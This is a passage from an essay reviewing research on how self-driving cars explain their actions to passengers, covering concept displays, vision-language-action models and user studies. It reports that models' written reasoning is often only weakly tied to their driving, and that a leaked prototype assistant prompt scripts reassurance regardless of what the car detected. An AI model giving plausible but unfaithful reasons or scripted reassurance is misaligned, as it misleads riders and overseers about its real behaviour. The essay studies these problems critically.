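The study ran online over three days with 74 people. On the first day, ratings were similar across all conditions. People whose displays kept adapting on the second and third days gave better ratings for everything the researchers measured, including trust, perceived safety and mental effort. The groups were small, though, with about 12 people in each of the six starting conditions, and the researchers split most of these again into adapting and fixed displays.

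A bigger concern is that the algorithm looked for designs that people trusted more, regardless of how reliable the car is. If a passenger trusted the car more with flickering labels switched off, the algorithm would tend to switch them off. A company that wanted calibrated trust would have to reward designs that help people notice when the car is wrong.

### A planner that works through named concepts

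Coloured objects show what the perception software found, but not what the planner did with it. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional tried to show this too, using the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how it works:

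1. A neural-network planner turns data from the cameras and lidar into an internal summary of the scene.
2. CW-Net, which sits in the middle of the planner, translates that summary into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner has to use those concepts when it chooses a path.
4. A display shows the concepts while the car drives.

Because the path depends on the concepts, a concept shown on the display can be an actual cause of the braking. The team trained the network on 130 million driving scenes with labelled concepts and to copy the original planner's decisions. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account, reports that driving performance stayed within 1 percent of leading planners.

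Kenny and colleagues tried it in a real car with a safety driver. In one case, the driver blamed a pick-up zone for the car's behaviour, but the concepts pointed to parked cars nearby. Someone who blames the pick-up zone will expect the same behaviour at the next one, even if no cars are parked there, and won't expect it beside parked cars elsewhere.

However, in that case CW-Net ran in parallel with the planner, so the planner's decision didn't depend on the concepts. They were inferred from the planner's internal state and could be wrong about what caused the decision. Checking the cause requires a separate test, such as moving the parked cars and driving past again.

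Tomov describes a check of this kind for a different stop. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers took the cone away, but the car still stopped. The display pointed to a stopped vehicle ahead, which the planner had hallucinated.

Removing the cone disproved the driver's theory but didn't prove the other one. A stronger test would be to set the "stopped vehicle" concept to zero and see whether the car drives on. Still, the example shows why a faithful explanation is useful even when it describes the street incorrectly. A passenger who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" and sees an empty road learns what mistake the software has made.

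The car consistently stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The display suggested that the cyclist concept played no part in the planner's decisions, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis found that a backup safety system had braked, while the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. The two accounts differ on why. MIT News says the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov says the car detected the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decisions on that. If Tomov is right, a coloured overlay would have hidden the problem, because it would have shown the cyclist in the correct colour.

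The 2024 paper also includes a user study with 120 people. MIT News reports that in online studies using real driving situations from Las Vegas, the explanations significantly improved non-experts' predictions of what the car would do. Predicting the car's behaviour is a much better test than rating one's trust in it, because predictions can be wrong. But "significantly" doesn't indicate how large the improvement was.

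The cases from the real car are few and come from an early experimental planner with notable gaps. The driver was also a professional who was watching the road and could brake. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi might understand the cyclist display just as well, but could only respond by asking the car to pull over.

CW-Net's guarantee also covers only the step from the concepts to the path. It doesn't explain why the network detected a stopped vehicle when the road was empty. Engineers choose the concepts in advance, so the display can't show a cause that isn't on their list.

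### Models that write their own reasons

A vision-language-action model has no such list. It takes in camera images, generates text about the scene, and then produces a path for the car. The text might be "stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", which a company could show to passengers with little extra work.

The models connect the text to the path in different ways. AutoVLA generates its reasoning as text tokens, then continues the same sequence with tokens that represent movements. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, a language model writes a short explanation, and a second network produces the path from the image features and the language model's internal record of that explanation. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene and compresses the result into a list of numbers for its planner, which doesn't receive the text itself.

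Even if the model produces its reasoning before the path, the reasoning may not affect the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that the reasoning can look coherent without being causally linked to the driving decision. Training may be part of the problem. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026), developers usually produce the reasons in the training data after the fact, instead of taking them from whatever determined the motion. A model trained this way learns to write plausible reasons for the drive.

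*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* discusses earlier work by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Planning could stay strong without the reasoning, or even without images, but it got worse without other information that the models received as text. Song and colleagues called the reasoning a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator". But comparing separately trained models doesn't show whether a particular model uses its written reasoning to plan.

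To find out, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, edited the words of four finished models and left everything else alone. They reversed the stated decision, for example, or replaced it with a decision from another scene. Any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of meaning = change in path after the edit − change in path after the paraphrase

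Suppose reversing the meaning of "stop for the pedestrian" moves the planned path by 0.5 metres on average, and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.3 metres. The change in meaning then accounts for only 0.2 metres. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 4 metres, the words affect the path far less than the images do. In the real models, too, changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras.

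The KAIST team also tested whether the models' stated reasons depended on what was in the street. They prepared 425 cases by erasing objects that three of the models had named as reasons, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. They then ran the models again to see whether the stated reasons and the path changed together. They concluded from both tests that the stated reasons are only weakly tied to the driving.

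### Right words, wrong cause

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber AV Labs (2026) found more mixed results in *VLADriveBench*, which tested ORION and two Alpamayo models in a driving simulator. ORION's stated intentions initially appeared to be the most faithful to its plans. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its planned movement in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the situation. For Alpamayo 1.5, the match fell as low as 13 percent near a stopped car, partly because the text still called for slowing down after the model's own car had already slowed to a crawl.

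Then they replaced the words. They took a text that ORION had generated while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. It shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. That looks like a model following its own reasoning, until you compare it with the nonsense versions:

| Text given to ORION | Average change in planned distance |
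|---|---|
| The original text | −0.437 m |
| The same words in random order | −0.429 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | −0.846 m |

The text affected the path, but not through its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues also wrote a text that called for acceleration, and it made ORION brake more. In normal driving, the words and the movement probably matched because both came from the same scene, much as the phantom car and the standstill had a common source in the wet-road experiment.

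Alpamayo 1.5 responded to what the text meant. A false statement about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel over two seconds by 0.346 metres, and a call to accelerate lengthened it by 0.083 metres. These small changes added up when the model drove. After 5.9 seconds of text about a car that wasn't there, the simulated vehicle was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

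On another road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its text described imaginary speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced the text with a call to accelerate, the model finished the route every time. A passenger who read "slowing for a speed bump" would have been told the car's real reason for slowing, even though the speed bump did not exist.

This doesn't fit easily with the KAIST result, which includes Alpamayo 1.5 among the models whose words are weakly connected to their planned paths. The simulator may explain much of the difference, because Alpamayo learned from real roads and may have relied more on the text when the simulated images were unfamiliar. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their measured effects as upper bounds. They also found that the text had less influence when a hazard was easy to see. The KAIST team compared single planned paths, and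 a weak effect on each path can still add up over a drive.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to meaning three to five times more strongly than the older Alpamayo R1. Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outcomes, but they say the newer model also had more data and a stronger language model, so the cause is uncertain. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes another study of Alpamayo models, in which this kind of training often improved the paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Both findings can be true, because training can give the words more influence without making them more accurate.

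*Drive the Thoughts* proposes checking during the drive whether the car's text and path agree. This would catch a car that accelerates while its text calls for braking, but ORION would probably pass the check most of the time. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* takes the reasons used in training from the state of the planner that produced the path. That gives the model better examples to learn from, but someone would still have to edit the finished model's text to see whether the model uses that text.

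### What robotaxi riders get

Waymo has kept its voice assistant separate from the driving software. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* announced that riders in the Ojai, its new purpose-built vehicle, could talk to Google's Gemini. They can ask it to change the temperature, find a coffee shop, explain a monument or have the car pull over. Apart from pull-over requests, it has no control over the car's movement, and it has no access to real-time driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) confirmed in August that the assistant was in the cars and operated entirely independently of the driving software.

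A rider can ask Gemini why the car has stopped, but Gemini has no data that would let it work out the answer. It could give general information about how Waymo's cars work, or guess.

Jane Manchun Wong found the instructions for an earlier prototype of the assistant by reverse-engineering Waymo's app, and published them in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*. The instructions, which are more than 1,200 lines long, forbid the assistant to explain, confirm or deny anything about specific driving events. If a rider questions a manoeuvre, the assistant must decline to answer and move straight to a general statement about safety. It must also distinguish itself from the "Waymo Driver", the company's name for the driving software, and never describe the car's perception as its own.

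The closest thing to an explanation of a manoeuvre in the script is an approved joke, which says that Waymo crossed the road "because it determined it was safe to do so".

A Waymo spokesperson told TechCrunch at the time that some of the features the company was working on "may or may not come to our rider experience", and the released product differs from the prototype in at least one way. The prototype had to send riders to a button on the screen if they wanted to pull over, while the released assistant accepts the request by voice. Waymo didn't mention in its announcement whether the ban on explanations survived.

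The ban is sensible, because an assistant without driving data would have to make up its explanation of a sudden stop, and a rider would have no way to know. The reassurance is harder to defend. If a nervous rider says that something seems close, the prototype has to respond that the Waymo Driver "sees all around the vehicle" and keeps a safe distance. It would give that answer whether or not the software had noticed the lorry, so the words may calm the rider but can't help anyone judge how much to trust the car.

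The screen is a better source than the assistant. Wong's document lists "CarView", a simplified three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives, among the views that riders could choose. CarView could show whether the software had detected the lorry. In the Ojai, what each of the three screens shows depends on where people are sitting, and a rider can choose a "Calm Mode" that dims their screen and reduces it to minimal trip information. Giving up that detail is reasonable for someone who isn't expected to take over.

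Colley and colleagues modelled their 2021 tablet display on cars like Tesla's and Mercedes-Benz's. Tesla's cars already had a screen in the centre of the dashboard. If the objects on that screen come from the optional outputs of Tesla's driving network, the screen may show a lorry that played no part in the car's decision.

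## Where explanation fails people without technical training

A passenger who hears "slowing for a cyclist" can check this explanation only by looking at the street. If the person crossing is on foot, the explanation is wrong, even if the car slowed at the right moment and for the right person. Researchers have tested how such mistakes affect people's opinion of the car, and whether explanations help people without technical training notice when the software is wrong.

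### The same driving with worse commentary

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, kept the driving correct and varied only the explanation. They made simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or another car running a red light. A voice and a dashboard display explained what the car was doing and why. Each drive had three versions:

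- Accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- Wrong description and wrong reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road," although the car was slowing for a pedestrian.

The 232 participants each watched nine drives in all three versions, in random order. They rated the car after every video, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10.

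| Average rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong description and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Every difference between versions was significant. The first row is surprising because the question was about the car's driving, which was identical in all three versions. Only the commentary could have lowered the rating, so people were using it to judge the driving.

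A passenger who hears the car call a pedestrian a cyclist may suspect that it is wrong about other things too. That suspicion is sensible if the same perception software supplies both the explanation and the planner. It is a mistake if a separate program writes the explanations, but passengers can't tell which design their car uses.

People also seem to have treated the car's explanations as a sign of what it might do next. When an explanation misdescribed the car's action, confidence fell by a further 0.45 points if the described action would have caused a crash.

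Kaufman and colleagues advise designers to get the description of the action right before working on the reason, but their ratings don't clearly support this. A wrong reason alone lowered confidence by 1.48 points, and adding a wrong description lowered it by another 0.84. The experiment never paired a wrong description with a right reason, so it can't fully separate the two effects.

The participants averaged 23.6 years old, 73.7 percent were female, and some were students earning course credit. Everyone rated all three versions, so who was in the group can't explain why the ratings fell. But older people, or people who ride in robotaxis every week, might react more or less strongly. The participants were also watching videos online, in no danger, and two out of every three explanations they heard were wrong. Seeing the same drive three times made the errors easy to spot and may have given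 away the purpose of the study. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars hardly changed over the study, so wrong explanations may mostly affect how people judge a particular moment.

### Vague words or visible mistakes

A car can avoid obvious mistakes in its explanations by giving less detail. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) compared vague and specific explanations in a driving simulator. The 39 participants wore a virtual reality headset and took three automated rides of about four minutes each, while a voice announced what was ahead and explained the car's actions.

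Software drafted the sentences in four steps:

1. A model made of decision trees, which had learned from labelled drives, predicted the car's action from a description of its surroundings.
2. The software compared the prediction with what the simulated car actually did.
3. If they matched, the software traced the series of tests that led one tree to its prediction, scored the importance of each and kept the ones above a threshold.
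4. It put the result into a template, which produced sentences like "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." If the prediction and the action didn't match, it filled the template using fixed rules and the simulator's own record of the scene.

Such a sentence explains why the tree predicted that the car would stop, which may not be why the car stopped. This mattered little in the experiment because the researchers edited the sentences. For the vague ride, they replaced every traffic light with "traffic sign", every pedestrian with "road user" and everything else that moved with "vehicle". For the two specific rides, they planted errors based on published data about which objects perception software tends to confuse. One of the 22 explanations was wrong in one ride, and 12 of 24 were wrong in the other. A wrong explanation might describe a car as a van, for example, or a green light as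 switched off. None of the errors affected the driving.

During each ride, participants could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. After each ride, they rated their feelings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
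| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

The paper's abstract and introduction describe the safety result differently, and the introduction is probably right. It reports that passengers given specific explanations felt significantly less safe when the car made many errors than when it made few, with the average falling from 4.93 to 3.86. The results section gives no p-value for that pair, but its average ranks imply a value of about 0.03 after correction for multiple comparisons. According to the abstract, passengers felt safer with specific explanations when the car made few errors, and less safe with vague ones. But those averages were 4.93 and 4.89, and the difference wasn't significant. Neither was the difference between the vague ride and the ride with many errors.

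Anxiety and the number of button presses were significantly higher in the ride with many errors than in either of the other rides. For the wish to take over, Omeiza and colleagues report a significant difference only between the vague ride and the ride with many errors, with a corrected p-value of 0.017. That result is less certain than it looks, because the p-value calculated from the average ranks is 0.017 before the correction and about 0.05 after it.

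The researchers also used a different route through the simulated town for each kind of explanation. They varied the order of the rides and balanced the events, but some of the difference could still come from the routes. Participants made five comments about aggressive driving after the ride with many errors in its explanations and only one after the ride with vague explanations. Perhaps that first route felt rougher, or the bad commentary made the same driving seem worse, as it did in the study by Kaufman and colleagues.

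### Are harmless errors worth hiding?

One participant felt less anxious during the ride with vague explanations because the car seemed to have "a better understanding of the surroundings" when it used general words. But general words are harder to get wrong. "Vehicle" is correct for a van, a car or a motorbike, so it will sound right even if the software has confused them. The explanations made this person more confident by leaving out information, though they contained nothing false.

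Revealing the errors can worry passengers without helping them. Another participant heard the car call a pedestrian a cyclist and felt slightly anxious and more inclined to take over, but still felt safe. The car had stopped for the pedestrian anyway, so the passenger didn't need to do anything.

The passengers didn't know that the researchers had designed the errors to be harmless. Unstable labels contributed to a woman's death in the Tempe crash, and someone whose car misnames half of what it encounters has good reason to worry, even if this ride goes well. Some of the extra anxiety may therefore have reflected calibrated trust, which explanations are supposed to produce.

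A car's explanations could be as specific as its software's confidence allows. "Slowing for someone crossing" is true whether the person is walking or cycling, and it gives the reason for braking. If the software can't determine whether anything is there, the car could tell passengers that too. Omeiza and colleagues recommend telling passengers how confident the system is, although they didn't test this. A company might find vague wording convenient everywhere, including where it hides serious failures to recognize objects. To detect this, an outside inspector would have to compare the explanations with the car's logs.

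### What people ask a car

Engineers usually decide in advance what an explanation should cover. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, let 17 people choose instead. The participants watched six real driving videos, which they believed came from a self-driving car, and typed questions to it. A hidden researcher typed the replies. The researchers sorted more than 300 questions by what people were trying to do:

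| Purpose | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Check the surroundings or the car's condition | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |
| Test a theory about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Challenge a decision | 18.5% | "What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit?" |
| Rebuild trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| Learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |

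An attribution map would answer very few of these questions. "Was anyone hurt?" isn't about the network, and some participants used questions to give instructions, such as "Can you slow down?" Four of the six videos showed a crash or a near-crash, so the shares describe what people ask when something goes wrong. Participants had few questions about uneventful drives.

A second experiment tested whether detail on request improves understanding. In it, 83 people in four groups watched the same six crashes or near-crashes. One group got no explanation. Another read a prepared account of each event, written from the car's point of view. A third could question a chatbot, and the fourth got both. Everyone then took a quiz on what had happened.

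| Group | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| Video only | 56.74 |
| Chatbot | 58.33 |
| Written account | 65.07 |
| Written account and chatbot | 65.07 |

The two groups given the written account did significantly better than the two without it. Being able to ask questions made no significant difference, whether or not people also had the account. The chatbot was right about 95 percent of the time when people asked about the event, so wrong answers weren't the main problem. But in the group that had just the chatbot, only 42 percent of the questions were about the event, and people who don't know what they have missed can't easily ask about it.

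The benefit of the written account is probably overstated, though. Molaei and colleagues based both the account and the quiz answers on the same expert notes, so the quiz partly tested whether people remembered what they had just read. The account was also accurate because human experts had analysed the events, whereas a car that had misread the scene would have produced a worse one.

The group with both forms of help scored slightly higher on a separate test of how self-driving cars work, 68 against 64 for each of the other groups, but the difference just missed statistical significance. It's hard to credit the chatbot for the difference, because only 48.2 percent of its answers to that group's questions unrelated to the event were correct. The chatbot used GPT-3, and a current model would probably do much better.

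Every participant in that test wrongly answered that self-driving cars can't recognise a stopped vehicle ahead. This result has little to do with the chatbot. The participants had just watched six crashes and near-crashes, and the explanations evidently didn't stop them from overgeneralising.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

People in the simulated rides could spot errors because the words didn't match what they saw on the street. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when people have to rely on the explanation. In each of 19 studies, 50 participants looked at explanations from image classifiers that identified birds or everyday objects. The class names were hidden so that participants couldn't use their own knowledge.

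The study tested four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to parts of training images. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct.

| Method and images | Judged correct when it was right | Judged correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
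| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People believed most of the predictions, whether they were right or wrong. For Grad-CAM on birds, they believed correct predictions only about 5 points more often than incorrect ones. The gap would be much larger if the explanations had calibrated people's trust.

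In a harder task, people saw four possible classes, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on bird images, they chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4 percent when it was wrong, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The heatmaps therefore helped people find the correct class only when the classifier had already found it. Kim and colleagues also found almost no link between how well a heatmap covered the object and how confident people were in the prediction, so a neater map may not be more useful.

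These weren't driving scenes, and a passenger does know what a bicycle looks like. Heatmap methods have also advanced. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), for instance, describes a test in which 200 people looked at heatmaps and named the object the model was focusing on. But a person could name the object correctly without knowing whether the model's answer was right.

Explanations in words can also mislead people. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

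Passengers can check only part of an explanation. They can see whether there is a cyclist, but not whether the car slowed because of the cyclist. In Kaufman and colleagues' example, the wrong reason named a road user who plainly wasn't there. They didn't set out to test explanations that match what passengers can see but give the wrong cause, such as "slowing for the cyclist" when the car had slowed for a shadow. The *HIVE* results suggest that most passengers would believe such an explanation. People may therefore lose confidence over a harmless wrong word and miss a false reason that hides a serious fault.

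### Feeling informed, trusting and predicting

An explanation can make passengers feel informed, make them trust the car, or help them predict what it will do, but doing one doesn't guarantee the others. Motional's safety driver, for example, trusted the car to stop for a cyclist but was wrong about what made it stop.

Participants in *HIVE* rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.8 out of 5 after finishing the task. The rating fell to 3.5 after they learned their scores. Several wrote that they had done worse than they expected, and none wrote that they had done better.

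Trust can be a misleading sign of how well an explanation works. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues against using explanations to calibrate trust, describes an experiment in which people dealt best with an AI model's wrong predictions under the conditions they liked and trusted least. It also cites evidence that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without judging its content.

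A display that passengers like may still leave them unable to tell when the car is about to make a mistake. The experiments on OCTET's counterfactuals and Motional's concept display came closer to testing this, because participants had to make predictions. Kaufman et al. and Omeiza et al. measured feelings, and the quiz by Molaei et al. tested what people knew about past events.

### A car that knows when to be quiet

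Even accurate explanations can be tiring, and for passengers the main drawback is the interruption. In Omeiza and colleagues' ride with one error, the car made 22 announcements in 256 seconds, about one every 12 seconds, and some participants found them repetitive. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes earlier research in which constant explanations overloaded drivers of partly automated cars.

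In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tried a remedy with 41 people in a simulated front passenger seat. Participants watched the road, did a phone task with regular breaks or watched videos on the phone. In one set of rides, the car announced every event immediately. In the other, it announced an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, delayed two messages by 20 seconds and didn't mention the other three events. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance.

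| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Announces everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |

The selective car interrupted people much less, but they didn't trust its choices more and found it less useful. Usefulness fell only where the car stayed silent. When a pedestrian crossed in front of a participant who was watching the road, its usefulness rating dropped from 4.71 to 2.39. The researchers had assumed that the passenger could see the pedestrian and didn't need to be told. But some participants wanted to know that the car had seen the pedestrian too, and one said that a message "confirms that the car noticed the event too."

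Delayed messages remained useful and felt less intrusive, so delaying routine news seems better than withholding it. When there is a pedestrian in the road, a short on-screen confirmation might be enough, though Hamid and colleagues didn't test that.

The best policy also depended heavily on the passenger. People who already trusted self-driving cars liked the selective version much more, with a correlation of 0.79 for appropriateness. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025) fits this result, arguing that designers shouldn't treat all riders and situations alike. The preference also creates a safety problem, because the people happiest with silence may include those who trust the car too much.

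Outside driving, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared summaries of a language model's reasoning with explanations that gave reasons both for and against its answer. Among people who had some idea how to solve the problem, those who saw both sides were less likely to accept wrong answers. A car could do something similar by displaying "probably a pedestrian, possibly a pole". But the participants could take time to think and reject the answer, which passengers usually can't do.

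### What passengers are owed

Someone who hands control of their body to a machine has a strong claim to know what it is doing. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision people, who can't check the street for themselves. They were used to trusting strangers with their lives, but one still wanted to be kept aware "because you're throwing all your trust in it." The challenges that Molaei and colleagues collected support the same view, because people wanted to dispute what the car had done and would need to know the reason for it to do so.

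People also seem willing to give up accuracy for explanations. *HIVE* asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. For high-risk uses such as driving, the average answer was 10.9 percentage points. If a model with explanations were right 85 percent of the time, one without them would have to be right about 96 percent of the time. Participants would therefore turn down a model without explanations that was right 90 percent of the time, although it would make a third fewer errors.

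This is a good argument that people want explanations, but not that they benefit from them. When the classifier was wrong, the same participants had just spotted the right answer little more often than chance. In a car, reducing serious errors by a third would matter far more than showing a heatmap.

The opposing view is that passengers benefit more from proven safety, a way to stop the car and a person who can help than from an explanation. Bus passengers rarely learn why the driver braked, and few feel wronged. They rely on the driver's licence, the company's record and the stop bell. An explanation also does little for a passenger who can't act on it, and it may frighten them.

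Interviews with riders partly support this view. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in China and took 22 rides themselves. When riders praised the service for being transparent, they meant that they could see the route and the price. They worried about having less control and not knowing what to do in an emergency, and the researchers found that the companies taught riders too little about this. But riders wanted both explainable feedback and emergency support. All 18 were under 30, and the group may not include people who tried a robotaxi once and refused to go back.

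Kaufman and colleagues come close to the second view when they advise companies to deploy explanations with confidence in their accuracy "or potentially not at all." Their experiment can't show that silence is better than a wrong explanation, because every video included an explanation. *When2Talk* included silence but no wrong explanations. A study that compared accurate, wrong and no explanations on the same drives would settle much of the question.

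A company that can't provide everything at once should provide the stop button and the human helper before the commentary, because they still work when the software has interpreted the street incorrectly. Explanations matter most when they can change what a person does, such as whether to stay in the car after a near miss or make a complaint. Most of those decisions can wait a few minutes, which leaves time to check the explanation against the car's records.

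Bad commentary can do harm even when passengers have a stop button. In Omeiza and colleagues' ride with many commentary errors, participants pressed a button to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe 4.9 times on average, about once every 56 seconds. They would surely have been more reluctant to stop the car in traffic. Still, if even a few of those presses had been real stops, wrong commentary would have left a correctly driven car standing in the road.
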